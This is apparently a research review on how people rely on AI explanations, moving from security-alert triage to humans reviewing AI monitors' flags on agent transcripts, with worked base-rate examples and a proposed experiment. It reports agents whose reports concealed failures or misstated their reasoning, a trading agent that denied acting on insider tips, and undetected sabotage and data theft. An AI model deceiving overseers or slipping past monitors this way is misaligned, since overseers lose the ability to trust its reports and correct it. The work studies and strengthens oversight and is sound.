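The two-sided format also did not seem to help people who already knew how to solve a problem. They were 80% accurate with the answer alone and 62% accurate with the two-sided explanation. These figures are based on few judgments, so the gap may be due to chance, but a list of possible objections could make someone doubt a sound judgment. Experienced analysts will often already know how to assess routine alerts.

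The objections can be weak. In the paper's example where the AI's answer is right, the argument against it mostly lists mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, without showing that the AI made any of them. A careful reader might notice this and accept the answer, but someone in a hurry may notice only that there are arguments on both sides.

The two-sided explanations could be up to 500 words long, twice the limit for one-sided ones. The paper does not report reading times, but 250 extra words take about a minute to read. For a SOC with 300 alerts a day, that would add about five hours of reading a day.

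### Two-sided arguments about a model that is usually right

People have good reason to be careful with an AI that is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead told people that the model was usually but not always right. The paper is part of the research on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems more capable than themselves.

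In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first estimated the probability that each answer was right, then discussed the question with an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked and gave a new estimate. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

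Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. People who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who had not, though the planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious. Someone who began 50% sure of the model's answer would have ended up about 74% sure after reading them, compared with 83% without them. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right.

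The evidence is mixed on whether reading both arguments helped people tell when the model was right. In general, people moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, but the planned test found no sign that reading both arguments widened that difference (p = 0.48). The arguments clearly made people less willing to follow the model, and they may also have helped people see when it was wrong. People's probability estimates were slightly less accurate overall after they had read both arguments, probably because the model is right 75% of the time, so following it is usually the better choice.

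The study also overstates how often people caught the model's mistakes. People answered correctly in 72 conversations about questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model argued for the right answer, so people only had to agree with it. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information or did both. Questioning a model can therefore help people catch its mistakes, but it helps less if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

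The conversations took a median of about seven minutes per question. That might be reasonable for a serious incident, but it is far too long to spend on every alert.

### Checking an answer with online research

Participants in the first study could not look anything up, so the researchers ran a second study that gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

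The two groups of freelancers spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, but were no more accurate than if they had accepted every AI answer. Those without the list scored 74% and those with it scored 73%.

They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one can find plenty of support for it. The researchers offered the second batch of freelancers a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect.

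Confirmation bias and misleading evidence are both plausible explanations. GPT-4 probably made mistakes on questions where the most obvious sources point to the wrong answer, and those sources could also have misled someone without confirmation bias. Ten other people researched the questions without AI and also averaged 73%, so the questions were hard even for people with no AI answer to confirm.

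The scores of those ten people varied far more, however. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Nearly everyone who saw the AI's answers scored close to the AI's own 75%. This would be expected if the answers raise the scores of weak participants and lower those of strong ones. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, so this is only a hint, but it is worrying for teams that rely on their best analysts to catch unusual attacks.

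The list of things to look up did not help and may have done harm. People who had it moved towards wrong answers as much as the others did but less towards right ones, so it made them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert. An AI that has misunderstood a question may also suggest the wrong things to look up.

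### Why earlier results looked more promising

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model working alone. They thought cross-examining the model might have helped people find its weaknesses. If so, conversation would be a good remedy for over-reliance.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and proposed a simpler explanation, that people may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The difference was larger in a second set of data, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

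A hypothetical example shows why that strategy works. Suppose a person is certain of the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model is right on 70% of those questions and 70% of the rest. The person answers the first 30% correctly and accepts the model's answers to the others, for a total of 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. This is higher than either would score alone, although the person has not caught any mistakes by examining the model's reasoning. The advantage comes from the person having information the model lacks, so it shrinks as models learn more.

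The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, because they probably asked more about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. On a reading task in the same research, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. But the reanalysis shows that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone, even when the person is not good at checking the AI. Analysts have the same kind of advantage when they know something about their own network that the AI doesn't, as the university analysts did with Cloudflare tunnels.

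### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources give people a starting point for checking an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Everyone saw each of these four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

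| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d' occur because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Many participants would have chosen the wrong answer even without Theta, so the acceptance rates overstate over-reliance.

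The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations mostly lowered the criterion, making people more willing to accept any answer. Sources raised d' by about 0.5 and barely changed the criterion, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming more suspicious in general. No other remedy here improved discrimination as clearly, and the sample is large enough that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

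Adding an explanation to the sources undid part of the benefit. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers with both and 68.2% with sources alone. But they also accepted more of the right answers with both, so an organisation with a very accurate AI might still want to provide both.

For answers without an explanation, adding sources took participants only about 11 more seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 more when it was wrong. One reason the increase was small is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Overall, participants clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available.

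People who opened a source still accepted most of Theta's wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

The links in this experiment were also unusually good. They all worked, and most led to accurate, relevant pages. Several participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there, so bad links could make over-reliance worse. A security report can cite a genuine record that has little to do with the alert, and the screenshots in the university SOC had the same weakness.

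Showing people the evidence directly may work better than giving them a link. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 online workers checked factual claims with an AI's help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that participants could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in this setting, and participants' comments suggest they often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The experiment may have missed a small increase, but the result fits the idea that explanations do less harm when they are easy to check.

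An ordinary explanation can sometimes make errors easier to spot. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Reading the AI's explanation, rather than seeing only its answer, raised acceptance of right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 72.5% to 52.5%. Discrimination between right and wrong answers rose from −0.28 to 1.17, a far bigger improvement than sources produced. The reported statistics imply only about 20 people per group, so the true effect could be much smaller, but it is hard to dismiss entirely.

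This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. In Marusich's experiment, people could also see the facts that the explanations discussed, but those facts did not settle whether the AI was right. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people that support this account. In those studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

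Some steps in a security rationale are easier to check than others. An analyst can quickly confirm that a sender's address matches a supplier's if the record is on the same screen. The statement "This activity is consistent with normal use" is much harder to test, and a rationale made up of such statements will probably persuade analysts more than it informs them.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of South Americans in Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

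In this experiment, a contradiction in an explanation always meant the answer was wrong. Noticing contradictions should therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it takes no more time than reading the explanation. But people still accepted most of the answers whose explanations contained contradictions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions to make them harder to miss, although they did not test this.

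The comparison is also limited because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and those three questions may have been easier. The researchers also say that people relied on contradictory explanations less than on no explanation, but the average acceptance rate was about 73% without an explanation, too close to the 69.7% with a contradictory one to show a real difference. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, so the absence of a contradiction is little evidence that an answer is right.

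### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

All of these remedies begin after people have seen the AI's answer. A more drastic approach is to make them judge the case first. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think before they can accept an easy answer. It could also prevent anchoring, where people adjust from the first answer they see instead of forming their own judgment.

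Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran experiments with invented criminal cases. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Participants also saw the verdict of a supposed AI system, which was right in the first two cases and contradicted the statements in the third. Half gave their judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, and the others gave it afterwards. Everyone also had to confirm or change the AI's verdict while it was on the screen.

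For the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who judged first gave the right rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's verdict. After the people who judged first saw the verdict, only 43.2% gave the right rating, which was not statistically significantly different from the 34.2% among people who saw the verdict from the start.

Few people accepted the AI's wrong verdict (10 of the 74 who had judged first and 15 of the 76 who had not). Most of the other wrong answers were "medium", so the AI's mistake mainly made people unsure. An analyst who has to close or escalate an alert has no middle option, and the experiment can't show what these people would have chosen without one.

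A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which the AI got wrong. People's own judgments were again closer to the evidence if they made them before seeing the AI's mistakes. But judging first made almost no difference when the AI's verdict was on the screen. Of those who had judged first, 31.3% got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

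Other experiments show the same limit. Participants in Recchia's studies all gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer and still deferred to it. Many of the students tested by Jones and colleagues also gave up answers they had been nearly certain of.

Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing an AI's wrong suggestion followed it less often and did better, though it still influenced them. *AI Watchdog* concludes that forcing functions, such as answering first, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much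 enjoy effortful thinking.

Judging first therefore has little reliable effect on discrimination once people have seen the AI's verdict. Its main value is an independent opinion that an organisation can record before the AI's verdict can influence it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, use the AI as a second opinion, and have another person or a committee examine any disagreements.

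This could catch many errors, but it would create a lot of work. If an agent cleared 800 emails, 40 of them wrongly, and analysts judged them the way the control group did in Bono's phishing trial, the third person would have to settle about 300 disagreements, about 33 of them over malicious emails.

The first judgment also takes time. Bono's analysts needed about 13% longer to review the emails without the AI than with it, which is a modest delay if they would have read every email anyway. The delay is much longer for alerts that require many searches, because an analyst who can't see any of the AI's work has to do those searches by hand.

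A SOC could save much of that time by showing analysts the records the AI has gathered and hiding only its verdict and rationale until they decide. Agudo's participants similarly had the witness statements to work from, and their first judgments were fairly good. But the AI would still choose which records analysts see, so an analyst who judged independently could miss an attack because the AI had searched in the wrong place.

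## What carries over to people who review AI oversight flags

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a written rationale makes people more likely to accept an AI monitor's wrong flags about another AI's conduct. Such an experiment would show some reviewers only the monitor's verdicts on a set of transcripts and others the same verdicts with reasons. In the closest studies, people either checked an AI's verdict on something another AI had produced or oversaw an agent without a monitor's help.

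### Checking an AI fact-checker

The closest experiment tested how people judge facts rather than conduct. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and ran it on sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate. Nine groups of online workers judged sentences while seeing different parts of its output, and a tenth group worked unaided. Each group had about 72 people.

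The main results cover 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about. It was right on only 60.5% of them, while unaided people were right on about 69%.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right, compared with unaided people | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, compared with unaided people |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Higher (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
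| Verdict alone | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Higher | Lower (p = 0.042) |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | Higher (86% against 71.3%) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if rationales cause over-reliance. However, Jain and colleagues compared each group with the unaided group and report no direct test of the verdict alone against the verdict with reasons. People who saw only the verdict also did slightly worse than the unaided group when the AI was wrong, and that drop might have been significant in a larger group. Adding just a confidence score to the verdict produced a significant drop, so the added information need not be an argument to have this effect.

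The same pool of workers later raised their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75% to 83%. Quoted evidence then stopped helping them on the uncertain sentences. The full output, with verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than working alone. The more skilled reviewers are, the more accuracy they can lose by following a machine that is less accurate than they are.

### Reviewing flags on AI-made adverts

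*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose staff review AI flags on the output of other AI models. The company generates short video ads from product pages, and AI judges check the ads for faults such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place. Each flag names the scene, the kind of fault and the evidence. Giving a flag a thumbs-up copies it into the reviewer's answer.

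Reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when the flags were on screen. Two reviewers who later saw the same 60 ads without flags marked 26% of scenes on average. One of them had reviewed the ads both ways, and marked 57% of scenes when the flags were shown and 19% when they were not.

The flags may have led reviewers to report faults that weren't there, or helped them notice real faults they would have missed. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product flags, but only 46% of such flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI judge's output. That gap could reflect over-trust, but the judge flagged 70% of scenes in the reviewed ads and only 47% in the separate set, so the reviewed ads probably had more faults. If the judge caught real faults and raised false alarms at the same rates in both sets, about 65% of the reviewed scenes had a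 real fault and about 84% of the flags were right, so accepting 75% would be reasonable. Those rates may well have differed, though, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags about mispronounced words, which anyone can check by replaying the line. The flags may also have helped sustain attention. Only one reviewer saw the ads both with and without flags. Without them, that reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, there was no such decline. This is one person's record, but it is a reason not to assume that hiding a monitor's output always improves judgment.

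### Judging transcripts with an AI's help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) included agent transcripts among the 3,957 test items in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Online workers judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Some worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model.

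The researchers took the most common answer among three people for each item. On items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the accuracy of this answer fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On items that Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with help.

One item shows how a wrong flag can mislead reviewers. An AI trading agent had bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but denied having acted directly on them. The official answer was that the message was not deceptive, and all three unaided people agreed. The three who had help read in a rationale that the agent was trying to obscure the basis for the trade, and all three called the message deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided people, so they seem to have followed the rationale without being convinced by it.

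People saw that rationale beside one for the opposite answer, so seeing both sides did not prevent the mistake. Across the deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time.

The study can't show that the rationales caused this, because no group saw the answers without them. The researchers also collected each condition separately and have no record of random assignment. On the 106 agent transcripts, accuracy was 66% with Sonnet's help and about 61% without it, so the help may even have improved accuracy there.

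An earlier experiment found no such harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions the AI was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came where the AI's suggestions were right, but people did no worse where the AI was wrong. The AI alone scored 37.7% on these questions, so people probably gained mainly by adopting its correct answers.

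### The agent's account of its own work

A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript may read two explanations by different models. The monitor's rationale gives reasons for thinking that the transcript does or doesn't contain a problem. The agent's account, in its reasoning, progress notes and final report, describes what it was doing and why. Both differ from the record of the agent's actions, which includes the commands it ran and their results.

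Reviewers should be careful about relying on an agent's own account of its behavior. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions, or their reports concealed failures. It also cites evidence that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

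Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. One person believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, even though the cart in the browser contained only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so these comparisons are imprecise.

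A monitor can also repeat the agent's account. Suppose an agent writes that it deleted some files to free up space, and the monitor clears the transcript, calling the deletion "routine cleanup". The reviewer then sees two explanations that agree, but the monitor may have based its explanation only on the agent's. Links to numbered messages help only if they lead to the deletion itself, not the agent's description of it.

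Even people who see a problem happen may fail to deal with it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants oversee an agent on live websites using four strategies. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they helped people much less with correcting such actions once they were visible. Success depended partly on whether people recognised when their judgment was needed. A monitor's flag could help them recognise this, but it would also suggest what they should conclude.

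A transcript reviewer may also know less about the task than the agent's user does. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Someone who reads a stranger's transcript afterwards can only review the result.

### How the two jobs compare

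Nobody has measured whether people who review AI transcripts defer to monitors more than security analysts do, but the differences between the jobs give some reason to expect that they do.

| | Security alerts | AI oversight flags | Likely effect on deference in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Real attacks are very rare | Serious misconduct is usually rare | Lower for flags, higher for clearances |
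| Ground truth | Often a fact that someone can look up | Often a judgment about intent or permission | Higher |
| Feedback | Late or absent for missed attacks | Perhaps even rarer for missed misconduct | Higher |
| Length of evidence | Usually a few records and lookups | Sometimes a very long transcript | Higher, especially for clearances |
| Reviewer expertise | Knows the organisation's network | May know the model but not the task | Lower for wrong flags if the reviewer is an expert |
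| Author of the rationale | A tool unrelated to the suspected attacker | Perhaps a model similar to the agent | Ought to be lower, but may not be |

The base rate affects people who review AI flags much as it affects SOC analysts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that misuse of AI agents is rare outside test sets and that a company can escalate only a small share of harmless transcripts. This gives reviewers reason to doubt flags and trust clearances, which could help explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags.

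The jobs differ most in how easily reviewers can establish the correct answer. A SOC can usually find out who owns an internet address, whereas people can disagree about how much an agent must disclose before its report stops being deceptive. Shi and colleagues found one transcript on which people seemed to have over-relied on an AI's "suspicious" verdict. When they read the transcript, they found the data theft that the AI had described, and the official label appeared to record only whether the theft had succeeded. In the MIT Solve experiment, rationales had their clearest effect when the criteria were matters of opinion, so they may be unusually persuasive to people reviewing oversight flags.

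Poor feedback probably makes reviewers even more deferential, as it did the students Jones and colleagues tested. If an agent's sabotage goes unnoticed at first, it might never be discovered, whereas many break-ins eventually are.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. This matters most for clearances, because no single message can show that a long transcript contains nothing bad. Xu and colleagues had unaided people judge 64 agent transcripts. The majority answer was right on 42% of them, compared with 58% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, so reviewers who do this badly alone have good reason to defer to an AI.

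Those people were online workers, and an AI company's own researchers should do better. But if the researchers resemble experienced mammogram readers, their expertise will help them more with rejecting false alarms than with noticing what the monitor missed.

Who wrote the rationale matters because similar models may make similar mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correctness of answers correlated at 0.60 between two AI models and at 0.41 between a model and unaided people. A monitor may therefore share some of the agent's blind spots, and a reviewer cannot tell this from a fluent rationale. That possibility makes an independent human judgment more valuable.

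### What happens to 100,000 transcripts

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. The monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore raises 90 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so about 8% of its flags are right.

Suppose that reviewers who see flags without rationales uphold 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and that adding rationales raises these rates to 98% and 45%. All four figures are invented, because nobody has measured these rates.

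| | Bare flags | Flags with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags upheld, out of 90 | About 86 | About 88 |
| Wrong flags upheld, out of 999 | About 300 | About 450 |
| Share of upheld flags that are right | 22% | 16% |
| Bad transcripts that escape, out of 100 | About 14 | About 12 |

Discrimination (d') is about 2.2 in both columns, and the rationales only lower the criterion (c), from −0.56 to −0.96. Reviewers uphold about three more correct flags and 150 more wrong ones, so the change is worthwhile only if catching one more bad transcript justifies about 55 more false accusations. That could be true for sabotage but probably not for a minor breach of instructions.

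The monitor's threshold matters at least as much as the reviewers. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at settings that flag less than 10% of harmless transcripts. At 10%, this company would get 9,990 wrong flags, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right even if the monitor still caught 90 bad transcripts.

Reviewers could not read that many. At Anthropic's pace of about 50 transcripts a week, even the original 1,089 flags would take 22 weeks. An automatic filter that removed 95% of them, as Anthropic's did for one monitor, would leave about 54. Even if all of those were correct, the filter would have discarded at least 36 of the 90 correct flags, and reviewers would not see them however much they deferred to the remaining flags. Anthropic's own flags may contain a very different mix.

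Nobody reads the 10 bad transcripts that the monitor missed either. They make up about one in 9,900 of the 98,911 unflagged transcripts. In the phishing example, a few hours of reading randomly chosen clearances was enough to find several of the agent's misses. Here, reading 50 random unflagged transcripts a week would turn up a bad one about once every four years. Reading the unflagged transcripts that the monitor rated most suspicious would probably be quicker, but would not find misconduct that it rated entirely normal.

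### What each error costs

Upholding a mistaken flag wastes an investigator's time and may lead a company to restrict a useful agent. Dismissing a correct flag leaves the problem in place. The problem also remains when the monitor wrongly clears an agent's behavior, and in that case there is no sign that anyone had a chance to notice it.

These errors do more harm if a company uses reviewers' decisions as training data. Suppose it penalises every transcript with an upheld flag in the example. About 78% of the penalised transcripts would show acceptable behaviour if reviewers saw only the flags, and about 84% if they also saw rationales. The agent could learn to avoid harmless actions that resemble misconduct. The 12 to 14 bad transcripts that went undetected would count as good behaviour. They would be a tiny share of the data, but they would contain the behaviour the company wanted to remove.

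Shi and colleagues warn that if AI help makes people repeat a model's errors, their feedback may reward unsafe behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues similarly describe a feedback loop in which training reinforces the results of weak oversight. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures how much damage the flawed feedback does. The damage probably depends on whether the errors are scattered or follow a pattern, and errors from a single monitor are likely to follow one.

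Reviewers' decisions can also make the monitor look more accurate than it is. In the example, 8% of its flags are right, but a company that trusted its reviewers would conclude that 35% were right if reviewers saw only the flags, or 49% if they also saw rationales. The monitor would seem to have improved when only its explanations had become more persuasive. If engineers then tuned it to produce more flags like those reviewers had upheld, it would learn to repeat the mistakes that reviewers had missed.

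### AI overseers that rejected correct work

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that detailed accounts of careful work made some AI models more suspicious when checking another model's output, though we might expect such accounts to fool them.

They gave five models 19 tasks in which an AI assistant had recommended a restaurant. The recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or violated one of them. When it violated one, a customer review on screen always exposed the violation. The researchers varied how the assistant described its work, from no description to a step-by-step account in which it explicitly claimed to have double-checked the relevant criterion. The experiment produced 4,551 usable judgments.

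The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, regardless of how detailed the account was. But they wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad hardly changed (d' was 2.4 without an account and 2.7 with a detailed one), so they had mostly become more willing to reject.

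Part of the problem was that, in half the conditions, the customer reviews did not show which restaurant they were about. The models gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections in those conditions. Labelling each review removed this complaint and greatly reduced wrong rejections. Even with labels, three of the models rejected more good recommendations as the account grew more detailed, often treating a claim as false when no review confirmed it. Two Claude Opus models, since superseded, barely changed, so the effect may be a weakness of particular models rather than a general feature of AI oversight.

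This finding is about the agent's account of itself, not a monitor's rationale. It matters to human reviewers mainly because a monitor with this weakness would send them more false alarms. The researchers calculate that, if half of the work is bad, the detailed account is worth including only when missing an error does at least about 15 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting good work. If only one item in 1,000 were bad, as in the transcript example, it would have to do about 15,000 times as much harm at the same error rates.

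The experiment included no people, who might react to detail differently from the models. The models had instructions to verify each claim and only a few short reviews to read. A person with a long transcript is more likely to skip the checking and take the detail as a sign of care, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed. A very conscientious reviewer could behave more like the models, because a longer rationale contains more statements that the reviewer can't confirm. That reviewer would uphold more flags if they grew more suspicious of the agent, or dismiss more if they grew more suspicious of the monitor.

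### Designing the missing experiment

A proper test would randomly assign transcripts to at least three conditions, in which reviewers see no verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict with its rationale. A fourth condition could show the verdict with links to the relevant messages but no argument, since quoted evidence did well in the fact-checking experiment.

The test needs both wrong flags and wrong clearances. Wrong flags are common, so researchers could take them from the ordinary queue once independent experts had confirmed that the transcripts were harmless. Wrong clearances are too rare to collect this way. Researchers would have to create them by building scenarios in which an agent is known to have misbehaved, running the monitor on the transcripts, and keeping the ones it cleared, along with its rationales. This would be more realistic than Bono's method of attaching a rationale from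 another email. It would also mean adding cleared transcripts to the reviewers' queue, where they don't normally appear.

Experts should check the planted cases without seeing the monitor's verdict, because a scenario doesn't always turn out as its designer intended. Shi and colleagues found a mislabelled data theft, and an experiment without this check would have counted agreeing with the monitor on that case as over-reliance.

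The number of judgments needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold.

| Acceptance of wrong verdicts in two conditions | Comparable result | Independent judgments needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | Rationale and bare verdict in the MIT Solve experiment | About 20 |
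| 46% and 17% | With and without the AI in the phishing trial | About 37 |
| 30% and 20% | A more modest effect | About 290 |

A company that added five planted clearances a week to its reviewers' queue could collect 37 for each of three conditions in about 22 weeks. Collecting 290 for each would take more than three years, so detecting a modest effect would require a dedicated trial or several companies working together.

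Judgments by the same person are also not fully independent. If each reviewer made ten judgments with a correlation of 0.1, the 290 judgments per condition would rise to about 550, which would take 55 reviewers per condition. Few companies have that many reviewers. Having every reviewer work in all three conditions, with different transcripts in each, would help because it compares people with themselves.

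Researchers also need enough correct verdicts to tell whether a rationale changes discrimination or only the criterion. Showing that the rationale affects wrong verdicts more than correct ones would take roughly twice as many judgments of each kind as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Logging which messages reviewers open would show whether they missed the evidence or saw it and discounted it.

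Planted cases would remain useful after the experiment because they give reviewers feedback that real clearances rarely provide. Researchers should withhold that feedback during the experiment, since it could make reviewers warier and change the behaviour being measured. They also need to remove the planted transcripts from the company's records before anyone counts them as real incidents or trains a model on them.
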